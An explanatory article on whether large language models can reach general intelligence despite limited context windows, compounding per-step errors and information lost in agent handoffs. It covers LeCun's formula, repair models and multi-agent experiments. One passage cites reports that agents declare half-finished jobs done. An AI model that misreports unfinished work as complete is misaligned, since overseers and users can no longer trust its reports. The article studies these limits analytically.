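# Whether large language models can reach general intelligence despite limited context and compounding errors

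## What the question asks

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a given text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the broad competence of a human being, rather than skill at chess or translation alone. One of the many disputes about whether LLMs can become AGI concerns long tasks. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so on long work it has to summarise what it has done or pass the work on. It can lose facts in each summary and make errors at each step. Some people conclude that no such system, alone or in a team, can do the sustained work that general intelligence demands. Others reply that humans also have small working memories, and solve hard problems by writing things down and working together.

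### Tokens and context windows

Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. Tokens can also be small pieces of an image or video, as Gartenberg explains in *What is a long context window?* (2024). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, according to the website AI Toolbox.

The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can attend to at one time. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, likens it to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and images, tool results, and the model's reply, including the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's service returns an error if the input alone is too long, and the output stops if the window fills up while the model is writing.

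By late 2026 leading models had context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, with input limited to 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that one cloud provider lists Claude Fable 5.2 at a million. Alibaba's new flagship also takes a million, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). The exception is a Subquadratic model that takes four million, which the company announced in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

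A model does not use all of its context window equally well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect that developers call context rot. Subquadratic reports a score of 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a test of retrieval from long inputs, so even a model built for long inputs misses some of the information in them.

### Agents, handoffs and teams

An agent is a model that runs in a loop: it acts, sees the result and acts again. To repair a program, it might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the failures and try something else. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. It carries out the model's commands, connects the model to tools and memory, retries failed actions and starts helpers. A better harness can let the same model finish measurably longer tasks, as Chen, Wang and Qu note in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey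 of 1,547 papers on long tasks. So when an agent fails at a long task, the cause may be the harness rather than the model.

Every action adds to the agent's history, and on a long job the history outgrows the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary. A handoff passes the work from one agent or session to the next through a message, summary or file. Agents can also write to and reread external memory, such as files, databases or code repositories outside the window. A fact in external memory survives compaction, but it has no effect on the work until an agent reads it.

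In a team, a lead agent typically divides the job, assigns the parts to helpers and collects their results. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes helpers that research, debug and build in parallel. In November 2026, Anthropic had a team of 1,000 agents reproduce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the shared database they worked through. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one agent led and 999 assisted, with no human directing them.

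A thousand agents with million-token windows can together have a billion tokens in view at once, but each agent sees at most a million of them and can learn what another knows only through a message or a shared record. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

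### Context, horizon and memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish context length, horizon and memory, which discussions of this subject often conflate. Context length is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. Horizon is the number of successive decisions or actions a task requires. Memory concerns whether information available to the whole system at one step or session is still available to it at a later one.

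Task length, context window size and lasting memory can vary independently. A model with a small window can work through a task of ten thousand steps if the harness keeps discarding or summarising what is finished, at some risk to correctness. A model with an enormous window has no lasting memory if every session starts with no record of earlier ones. An assistant that stores a customer's preferred date format has lasting memory, even if it never faces a task of more than three steps. Claude Fable 5 illustrates the difference between task length and window size. Its window holds one million tokens, but Anthropic reports that it stays focused across millions of tokens on long-running tasks and improves its work by using its own notes.

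A larger window therefore relieves only part of the difficulty. Finite context becomes a problem when a task's horizon carries it past the window and the system's memory does not make up the difference. (The similar phrase "time horizon" names a measurement of models: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.)

### What "general intelligence" could mean

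*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It counts a system as AGI if the system equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, count for 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both scoring zero on long-term memory storage.

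They measure AI against one person, not against the pooled knowledge and skills of all educated people, and they distinguish human-level AI from what they call economy-level AI. They do not discuss whether a team of agents could take the test as a unit, but they would discount much of what such a team relies on. They use the term "capability contortion" for a strength that covers for a weakness, such as using a huge context window in place of long-term memory or searching a database in place of remembering. They argue that long context windows do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and that models lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training.

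Even so, their definition does not directly require work on long tasks. The test batteries consist mostly of short exercises, such as recalling a list or planning a trip, and none of the ten abilities is sustaining a project for a month. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that this definition also leaves unstated whether performing well in response to prompts is enough to count as AGI.

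In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a different approach called "Levels of AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises their framework as grading systems by depth (performance on particular tasks) and breadth (the range of tasks). Neither measure depends on how many models did the work, so a team of models with tools could in principle earn a grade as readily as a single model.

Economic definitions go further in that direction. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Replacement AI", which they distinguish from AGI, as an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. A profit threshold doesn't distinguish between one model earning the money and a thousand earning it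 together. Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit is also a poor sign of intelligence, since products that aren't intelligent, such as the iPhone, have earned billions.

How strongly a result supports a claim of general intelligence depends on the definition. If a team of agents with good files and tests completes a year's work, that is strong evidence of general intelligence under an economic definition. The same team might still fail to meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because none of the agents can remember the previous day without looking it up.

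### The sceptical argument

Stated in full, the argument from limited context and compounding errors runs as follows.

1. A model can attend to only a finite amount of text at once.
2. Long work involves more text than that, so agents must summarise it or hand it on.
3. Summaries and handoffs lose information that later work needs.
4. Errors enter along the way, and they accumulate.
5. Therefore systems built from such models fail at work beyond a certain length.
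6. General intelligence requires the ability to do work of that length.
7. Therefore such systems cannot reach general intelligence, alone or in teams.

Suppose a company asks a team of agents to replace its billing software, a month's work. The agents read and write five million tokens a day for twenty working days, or 100 million in all. A single agent with a million-token window would have to compact its history at least 99 times to do the same work. If each summary ran to 10,000 tokens, it would be about one hundredth as long as the history it replaced.

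On the second day, the finance department explains that tax on contracts signed before 2015 is rounded on each line of the invoice, while tax on newer contracts is rounded only on the total. The agent that reads this writes the code correctly, but the next summary lists the tax code as finished and leaves out the exception. A week later, another agent tidies the tax code, finds two rounding rules but only one in its notes, and deletes the older rule as a leftover. The tests still pass because they contain only recent contracts. Other agents then build refunds, reports and audit files on the wrong totals, so the same mistake is now in four places that are consistent with one another. On the twenty-eighth day, a trial run produces different results from the old system, and no agent has the explanation in its context window.

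Reports on real systems give some support to each part of the story. *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a July 2026 blog post, observes that a model can hold the big picture or one of a dozen detailed views, but not all of them at once. It adds that compaction and memory systems often mangle data, miss what is important or carry forward old assumptions that the model then struggles to question. Chen and colleagues describe the symptoms across a whole task, where agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal.

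Some of the premises are better supported than others. The first is a fact about present models, and the second follows from it for any job whose working record exceeds the window. The third is supported by the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. But the theorem does not show whether the lost information mattered, and most of the 99% of tokens that the billing team discarded were probably of no further use. The fourth premise is partly arithmetic, since the chance of a flawless run shrinks with every added step, but it also assumes that nobody catches the errors. A checker is anything that can tell whether a piece of work is right, such as a test suite or a reviewer, and a single test on a 2014 contract would have exposed the deletion within minutes. The sixth premise depends on how general intelligence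 is defined, and it does not follow from the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

### A cost, a ceiling or a bar

How much the argument proves depends on how strongly one reads the fifth line.

On the mildest reading, limited context and accumulating errors only make the agents less efficient. They finish the billing project, but spend a large part of the month rereading old messages, writing extra tests and redoing work. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it is compatible with most definitions of general intelligence. The exception is a definition that includes price, such as that of Replacement AI. A system that finishes every job at ten times the wage of a human team does not meet that definition.

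A stronger reading is that models of a given quality have a ceiling on task length. This year's models usually complete a week's project but fail at the billing project. Time horizons measure a ceiling of this kind. If AGI requires month-long work, the ceiling rules it out for now, but it limits later models only if something stops it from rising. *Current Limitations of LLMs* takes roughly this view. It describes the faults as serious in 2026 but says it is easy to imagine that developers will overcome them. "Model quality" is a loose term here, since Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

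On the strongest reading, limited context and compounding errors rule out general intelligence in principle, so no improvement in models, harnesses or teamwork would ever be enough. That conclusion needs stronger premises than the ones above. Handoffs would have to lose something that the work needs and that no agent can recover, and errors would have to build up faster than any checker could remove them. In the billing project, the finance department's message is still in the company's mail archive. A sceptic would have to show that no arrangement of such agents could reliably know when to go back and look for it, not just that the agents overlooked it this time. No number of failures in existing systems can establish that alone, although such failures are good evidence that these limits make the work harder and can be used to locate a ceiling.

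## The argument that errors multiply with length

The best-known argument that errors accumulate comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now chairs AMI Labs. It concerns autoregressive models, which include most LLMs and write one token at a time, choosing each one based on those before it. LeCun is describing errors within a single answer, but the same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task.

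### LeCun's formula

Imagine every possible answer to a question as a path through a branching tree, where each fork is a choice of token. Some paths are correct answers, and most are not. Let e be the probability that a given token takes the model off the correct paths. To write a correct answer of n tokens, the model has to avoid such a token n times in a row. If e is the same every time,

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

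The chance of a flawless answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of a 1% error rate per token, at which a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a flawless answer halves about every 70 tokens at that rate, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

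In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), LeCun concludes that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" unless researchers redesign them. In a Twitter thread reproduced on the notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he argues that training can reduce e, the probability of an error at each token, but cannot eliminate the problem.

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun explained why he thinks e stays above zero. Fridman asked whether the truth in the training data would pull a model back toward correct answers. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the rest is too varied for any training set to cover. He also called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". His slides for a New York University talk in September 2025 include that assumption next to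 the formula, according to the trade site PPC Land.

### Judging a whole answer at once

LeCun's remedy is a model that scores an answer as a whole. An energy-based model takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a number that is near zero if the two fit and large if they don't. The system then searches for the answer with the lowest number. In the interview, LeCun proposed searching over an abstract representation of the answer. The system would adjust the representation little by little to lower the number, and a simple decoder would turn the result into text. The system would choose the whole answer before any of its wording, and it could search longer on hard questions.

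Energy-based models are difficult to train because they have to learn to give bad answers high numbers, and there are far too many bad answers to include in training. Turning the numbers into probabilities is also impractical. Miranda's draft post *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) estimates that, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an autoregressive model computes about a million scores to write ten tokens, while an energy-based model would have to sum over 10^50 possible sequences. An energy-based model can still compare two answers without this sum, which cancels out in the ratio of their probabilities.

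Miranda also points out that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, works like a hand-built energy function because it accepts or rejects a complete proof. An LLM that submits its drafts to Lean can have whole proofs checked, even though it still writes one token at a time. LeCun objects that such arrangements are inefficient. He told Fridman that generating many candidates and keeping the best is "incredibly wasteful". Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun has also called chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a very inefficient way to approach reasoning. But the formula was supposed to show that LLMs are doomed, and their inefficiency doesn't establish that.

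LeCun still regards LLMs as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026), but in 2026 he has mostly argued that they lack contact with the physical world. In an interview reported by IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said that the largest models train on about 100 terabytes of text and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone. That argument doesn't depend on the length of an answer, so it could be right even if the formula is a poor model of LLMs.

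LeCun has also changed his assessment of mathematics. The Harvard slides list reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things LLMs are not good for. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, as IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). This fits poorly with the formula, under which long proofs should be among the first things to fail, because one false step can invalidate them. Predictability may be part of the explanation, and another part is that software can check programs and formal proofs.

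### From tokens to steps

For long tasks, the step is a more useful unit than the token. A step might be one edit to a file, one calculation or one search. Let p be the step accuracy. If every step has to be right, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. To find the longest task that succeeds at a chosen rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H ln p = ln s, and so

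H = ln s / ln p

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using assumptions like LeCun's. It gives the following task lengths, in steps:

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Both sides can use this table. A sceptic can point out that a model that gets 99% of steps right has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and that doing so reliably requires even higher accuracy. Razied, a commenter whose defence of LeCun appears in the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, says that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat" but would only double the length of a coherent sequence.

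Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that progress can seem to stall on short tests while the length of tasks a model can complete keeps doubling. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the task a model can complete half the time by 624 steps.

Whether the formula is good or bad news therefore depends on how far developers can keep cutting the error rate. Miranda hypothesizes that the leading laboratories have used data, computing power and further training to reduce it enough for models to handle the lengths their users need. His evidence is that a person had to supervise almost every step in 2022, whereas long runs by agents are routine in 2026. But harnesses also improved over those years, so the change doesn't show how much the models' own error rate fell.

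If the billing project from the previous section takes 10,000 steps, an even chance of a flawless run requires an error rate of no more than about one in 14,400 steps, and a 99% chance requires no more than about one in a million. These rates are dauntingly low if the agents can never correct a mistake.

### What the formula assumes

The algebra is undisputed, but the formula assumes that there is only one right path, that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

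Bachmann and Nagarajan formalise the argument with a single correct response that the model must match token for token, so even a harmless synonym counts as an error. LeCun's tree instead contains many correct answers. Majumdar's working paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise counts a paraphrase as correct, and accepts any program that passes the tests.

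The generous definition makes e hard to measure, though. Suppose a model writes a wrong sum, then notices and corrects it. If the finished answer counts as correct, the wrong sum is still in the tree of correct answers. So e covers only the mistakes that the model fails to correct, and visible mistakes in 1% of tokens do not mean that e is 1%.

The chance of error varies from token to token. Many tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, are nearly impossible to get wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates a few key tokens, which depend on distant context, from the rest. It cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text are key tokens. Suppose each key token fails 1% of the time and the others never fail. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 90 key tokens, so the probability that it is correct is 0.99^90, or about 40%.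 If every token failed 1% of the time, the probability would be about 0.004%.

That is a huge difference, but both curves are exponential. Reliability stops falling exponentially only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a book needs only a limited number of critical decisions, for instance, its reliability stops falling once they are made. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that this often happens, but their evidence doesn't establish it, because they also describe the share of key tokens as stable, which means the number grows in proportion to the text. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

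The error rate can also rise. Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although models that reason before answering largely avoid this.

Assuming that errors are independent can underestimate how often a model completes a long task without a mistake. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, and it completes 51% of 200-step tasks without a mistake. If its errors were independent at the same average rate, it would complete only 13% without one. Correlated errors are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs have none. However, correlation also makes mistakes harder to catch.

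LeCun's conclusion doesn't require errors to be independent. If the chance of a fatal error at each token, given that the answer is still on track, stays above some fixed positive minimum, the probability that the answer remains on track still decays exponentially with length. The strongest replies therefore concern whether models can recover from errors.

LeCun's argument assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. In a comment on the LessWrong post, the writer Gwern argued that LeCun is plainly wrong because "inner monologue works". A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that error can only grow, but it doesn't show how often models catch their mistakes, or whether they do so on a job that lasts for weeks.

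Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model that makes errors while writing may still have learned to predict the next token almost perfectly, and that a program wrapped around it could detect an error, go back and try again. On their account, compounding errors show that the model can fail to carry out a plan, but not that it never learned one.

### A model with repair

Miranda proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model with two states. At each step the work is either on track or off track. Work that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and work that is off track gets back with probability r, the repair rate. If x is the chance that the work is on track now, the chance after one more step is

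(1 − e)x + r(1 − x)

In the long run x settles at the value that a further step leaves unchanged. At that point the flow of work going wrong equals the flow of work being put right, so ex = r(1 − x), and

x = r / (r + e)

With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 20%, the work has about a 95% chance of being on track at any step in the long run. On average, it stays on track for 100 steps and then takes five to recover from an error. The chance of being on track is the same after 10,000 steps as after 1,000. By contrast, LeCun's formula gives a 0.004% chance of success after 1,000 steps. The two-state model reduces to his formula if the repair rate is zero.

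The repair model gives the chance that the work is in good order at a particular moment, such as the day of delivery, which is what the customer cares about in most projects. A run of 1,000 steps without a single error is still just as improbable as it was without repair.

The ratio of r to e matters more than either number alone. If agents repair only 1% of faults per step, the long-run figure drops to 50%. The kind of work also matters. Majumdar argues that errors in code tend to stay where they occur, while one bad choice in a poem can affect everything around it. The revised paper, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), shows that occasional checks can hold down the accumulated error, assuming the checker is never wrong.

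### Errors that escape repair

The two-state model leaves out irreversible errors. An agent might delete the only copy of a database or pay the wrong supplier, and no later step can undo it. If each step has a probability d of such an error, the chance of avoiding one for n steps is (1 − d)^n. This is LeCun's formula with the smaller number d in place of e. Suppose agents err on 1% of steps and one error in a hundred is irreversible. Then d is 0.01%, and the chance of avoiding an irreversible error falls to half after 6,931 steps. Backups reduce d, and so does requiring a person to approve every payment.

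An error that nobody notices does the same damage, even if it would be easy to undo. The deleted tax rule in the billing project is an example, since its repair rate was close to zero. If one error in twenty is of this kind, and agents err on 1% of steps, the chance of avoiding such an error falls to half after 1,386 steps. That is about twenty times the 69 steps given by the formula without repair, but the chance still decays exponentially.

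In the best restatement of LeCun's case, these unnoticed errors are not just bad luck, because whatever causes a model to make a mistake may also prevent it from detecting the mistake. Razied gives the example of a model that writes a chess commentary and wrongly states that the queen has been captured. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has had few examples of how to correct them. It continues as if the queen were gone, and the commentary moves further and further from the real game. Although Arbuzov and colleagues reject LeCun's formula, they describe the same result as fluent but wrong text. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) also starts from the observation that an early error can spread through the rest of the reasoning.

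A model may even have some internal sign that its output is wrong and still continue. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model can treat continuing a faulty text as its task. In the mathematical model in Majumdar's working paper, each departure from the correct text makes further departures more likely, so reliability can fall faster than exponentially.

Razied adds an argument from information theory that if a model's predictions differ at all from the process that generates human text, its long outputs become exponentially improbable as samples of human writing. The post's author replies that improbable text isn't necessarily bad, since a new person also writes things nobody else would have written, and that what matters is whether each thought follows sensibly from the last.

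Theorists have asked whether next-token training itself produces this kind of drift. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats such training as a form of imitation learning, or learning by copying an expert. It finds no fundamental reason for errors to grow with length and suggests that the growth seen in practice comes from imperfect learning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that error growth depends on whether the model can represent the process it imitates. If it can, enough data brings its output arbitrarily close to the original at any length. If it can't, then in the worst case any training method that adds up errors token by token magnifies the mismatch in proportion to length. Other methods can avoid this in principle, but the one the paper analyses requires too much computation to be practical.

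Both results concern learning by imitation. Razied accepted that a model could stay coherent if it trained on enough examples of its own mistakes and their corrections, but he doubted that anyone could collect enough.

Bachmann and Nagarajan worry instead that a model may never learn to take the right step at all. In their puzzle, several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. During training, the model sees the correct path so far and predicts the next point. After the first move, it can do this by looking up the only onward connection, so it learns almost nothing about how to choose the first move, which is the only hard part. Two kinds of model failed the puzzle, even on examples like those in their training. Training them to predict several tokens ahead fixed this in some settings.

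Another review by the same model is unlikely to raise the repair rate for a mistake like that, because the model has the same blind spot when it reviews as when it writes. Testing the work against known results avoids this problem.

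## The argument that every handoff loses information

An agent can get every step right and still fail because its starting message left something out. In the billing project, the agent that deleted the older tax rule acted sensibly on the notes it had. Some sceptics argue that such omissions are unavoidable in long work, because a summary cannot contain more information about the right answer than the record it came from.

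### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela (2026) state this argument mathematically in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, and let C be the full context that a single agent would have, including its own earlier reasoning. In a team, one agent writes a message M = g(C), where g may involve some randomness. The next agent sees M but not C.

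The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. If the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and C settles which, then I(Y; C) is one bit. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

To prove it, split the information that C and M jointly carry about Y in two ways:

I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

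The term I(Y; M | C) is the information M adds about Y for someone who already has C. It is zero because the sender wrote M using only C. That leaves I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M). The last term is the information about Y lost in the handoff. It cannot be negative, so I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

Tran and Kiela then show what this means for errors. Write P(C) for the lowest error rate that any method of answering can achieve from C, and P(M) for the lowest rate from M. Take any method that works from M. An agent that has C can write the message M itself and then apply the same method, and it will be wrong exactly as often. The best method that uses C is therefore at least as good as the best method that uses M:

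P(C) ≤ P(M)

The same reasoning applies to longer chains. If the second agent writes a new message from M alone, that message contains no more information about Y than M does. A fact lost at one handoff cannot reappear later unless some agent gets it from outside the chain.

The theorem proves that handoffs cannot add information about the answer, which is weaker than the claim that every handoff loses some. Its inequality allows for equality, where the message keeps everything in C that bears on Y and the handoff loses nothing relevant.

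### A comparison at equal budgets

Teams of agents usually write much more text than a single agent, so a team that scores higher may simply have done more computation. Tran and Kiela therefore gave teams and single agents the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes as reasoning before its answer. They tested caps from 100 to 10,000 tokens on four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections that require a model to combine several facts about the world, and kept only the MuSiQue questions that chain four facts together.

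They tried five team designs. The sequential team is the closest match to a single agent: a planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in order, and an aggregator writes the final answer. In the other designs, workers solved separate subtasks in parallel, took roles such as solver and sceptic, debated one another, or answered independently before a judge picked one answer. Average accuracy over the four models and both collections was as follows:

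| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a cap of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent led the sequential team by three to four points. It also used fewer tokens. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a cap of 10,000, the single agent and the team of independent workers both scored 26.3%, but the single agent wrote 1,307 thinking tokens on average and the team wrote 5,571.

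The teams did better only at the smallest budget, and Tran and Kiela's explanation is that 100 tokens are too few for any useful reasoning. Another cause is that Gemini does not keep strictly to the cap. On FRAMES, the sequential team running on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% against the single agent's 36.8%, but by Google's count the team used 281 thinking tokens and the agent used 84. On the two open models, which kept to the cap, the sequential team led by 0.7 to 3.4 points.

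Debate was the most consistently strong team design, and in one case it clearly beat the standard single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a cap of 5,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the standard single agent scored 41.9%. When the single agent was prompted to weigh several interpretations before answering, it scored 45.5%, which is within the margin of error of debate's score. Debate used about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent with that prompt and about three times as many as the standard single agent.

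These results are only a mild test of the theorem, because each worker in the sequential team had more than a single message to work from. Its prompt contained the original question, the whole plan and all earlier outputs, but not the reasoning behind those outputs. Each worker also got only a share of the token budget, which could explain part of the team's deficit.

Tran and Kiela's analysis of the mistakes also suggests that lost facts were a minor cause. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team reached the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. In the others, the correct answer never appeared in the team's reasoning. The team had typically looked at more people and places and drifted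 from the question.

### Why a short message can beat a full record

The theorem compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but real models use long or confusing contexts imperfectly, so a short message may help them more than the full record. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some tokens in Qwen3's reasoning with random ones before it answered. The single agent led the sequential team 24.3% to 21.7% with 30% of the tokens replaced, but the team led 22.5% to 20.0% with 70% replaced. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

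Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate how long a task has to be before a team of agents does better than a single agent. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that losses add across steps. In their model, each step adds k tokens to a single agent's context, and each token in the context raises the loss per step by λ. This increase is the attention tax. A chain of fresh agents, each taking one step, instead starts every step from a summary of s tokens, but each handoff adds a loss h, the handoff tax.

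At step t, the single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would, so its extra loss is λ(k(t − 1) − s). Averaged over all the steps after the first in a task of L steps, that comes to λ(kL/2 − s). The chain wins once this average exceeds h, which means

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, each summary is 300 tokens long, λ is 0.000005, and h is 0.02, or about a 2% chance of failure per handoff. A single agent is better for up to 21 transactions, and a chain that hands over after every transaction is better beyond that. If h rises to 0.05, the chain is better only from 52 transactions. With h at 0.02, the best arrangement gives each agent four or five transactions instead of one. If a model's accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills, λ is zero and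 the single agent is never worse, as Tran and Kiela conclude.

They then measured both taxes on a ledger task and predicted that a chain of agents taking five steps each would overtake a single agent once the task reached ten steps. The chain did outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. But they tested only one model on one task, and no lengths near ten steps, so the result is stronger evidence that a crossover exists than that the formula puts it in the right place.

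The theorem also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. A 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes contains complete information about those primes, yet nobody has published a practical way to recover them. An agent that receives the two primes has no more information than an agent that receives the product, but it can answer questions that the other cannot. Similarly, a colleague's finished analysis adds no information, in the theorem's sense, to the documents it is based on, but it can save the next agent a week of work.

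Agents also learn things that were in neither C nor M when they run a test, open a file or query a database, so the inequality no longer applies in its simple form. Tran and Kiela left tools out of their study, although agents depend on them for most long tasks.

In some teams, no single agent could have C. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) considers agents that hold different private information and often cannot share all of it. Comparing such a team with a fully informed single agent is irrelevant, because the agents can combine what they know only by communicating. The paper notes that current agents do not do this reliably.

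### Decisions that nobody writes down

Practitioners also make the argument without information theory. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) draws on experience at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and imagines a lead agent that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The lead agent asks one helper for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the lead agent has to combine them.

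Yan argues that helpers need more than the original request, because a real job involves a long conversation and earlier use of tools, and any detail in them may change what the request means. Yan's first principle is therefore to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the complete record of what an agent did.

Even complete traces don't solve the problem if the helpers work at the same time. Each can see everything that happened before the split, but not what the other is doing now, so the bird and the background may still have different visual styles. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". A programmer who writes a function also decides how to name things, what to do with an empty input and which errors to ignore. Few of these decisions appear in a report saying that the function is finished, so another agent can make conflicting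 choices elsewhere without knowing it.

In 2025, Yan advised using one agent with one continuous history. For jobs that outgrow the context window, Yan suggested having a separate model compress the history into key details, events and decisions, but warned that this is hard to get right and that such an agent will still eventually reach a limit.

Cognition has since changed part of this advice. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that teams of agents work in practice if only one agent writes the code and the others contribute advice. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan thinks this is because a reviewer with a short, clean context reasons better and can question assumptions that the first agent took from the user.

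So withholding information can improve a handoff, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of sharing everything. The reviewer can start with so little because it has the code and can look up whatever else it needs. The coding agent, which has the user's instructions, then uses them to decide which findings to act on.

The original complaint still applies when several agents write code in parallel, a setup that Yan says few people have adopted. Managing agents act as if their helpers had the same information, when they don't, and helpers don't share findings that should change each other's work unless developers make a special effort to ensure it. Yan concludes that "the open problems are all communication problems".

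### Why a summariser cannot know what will matter

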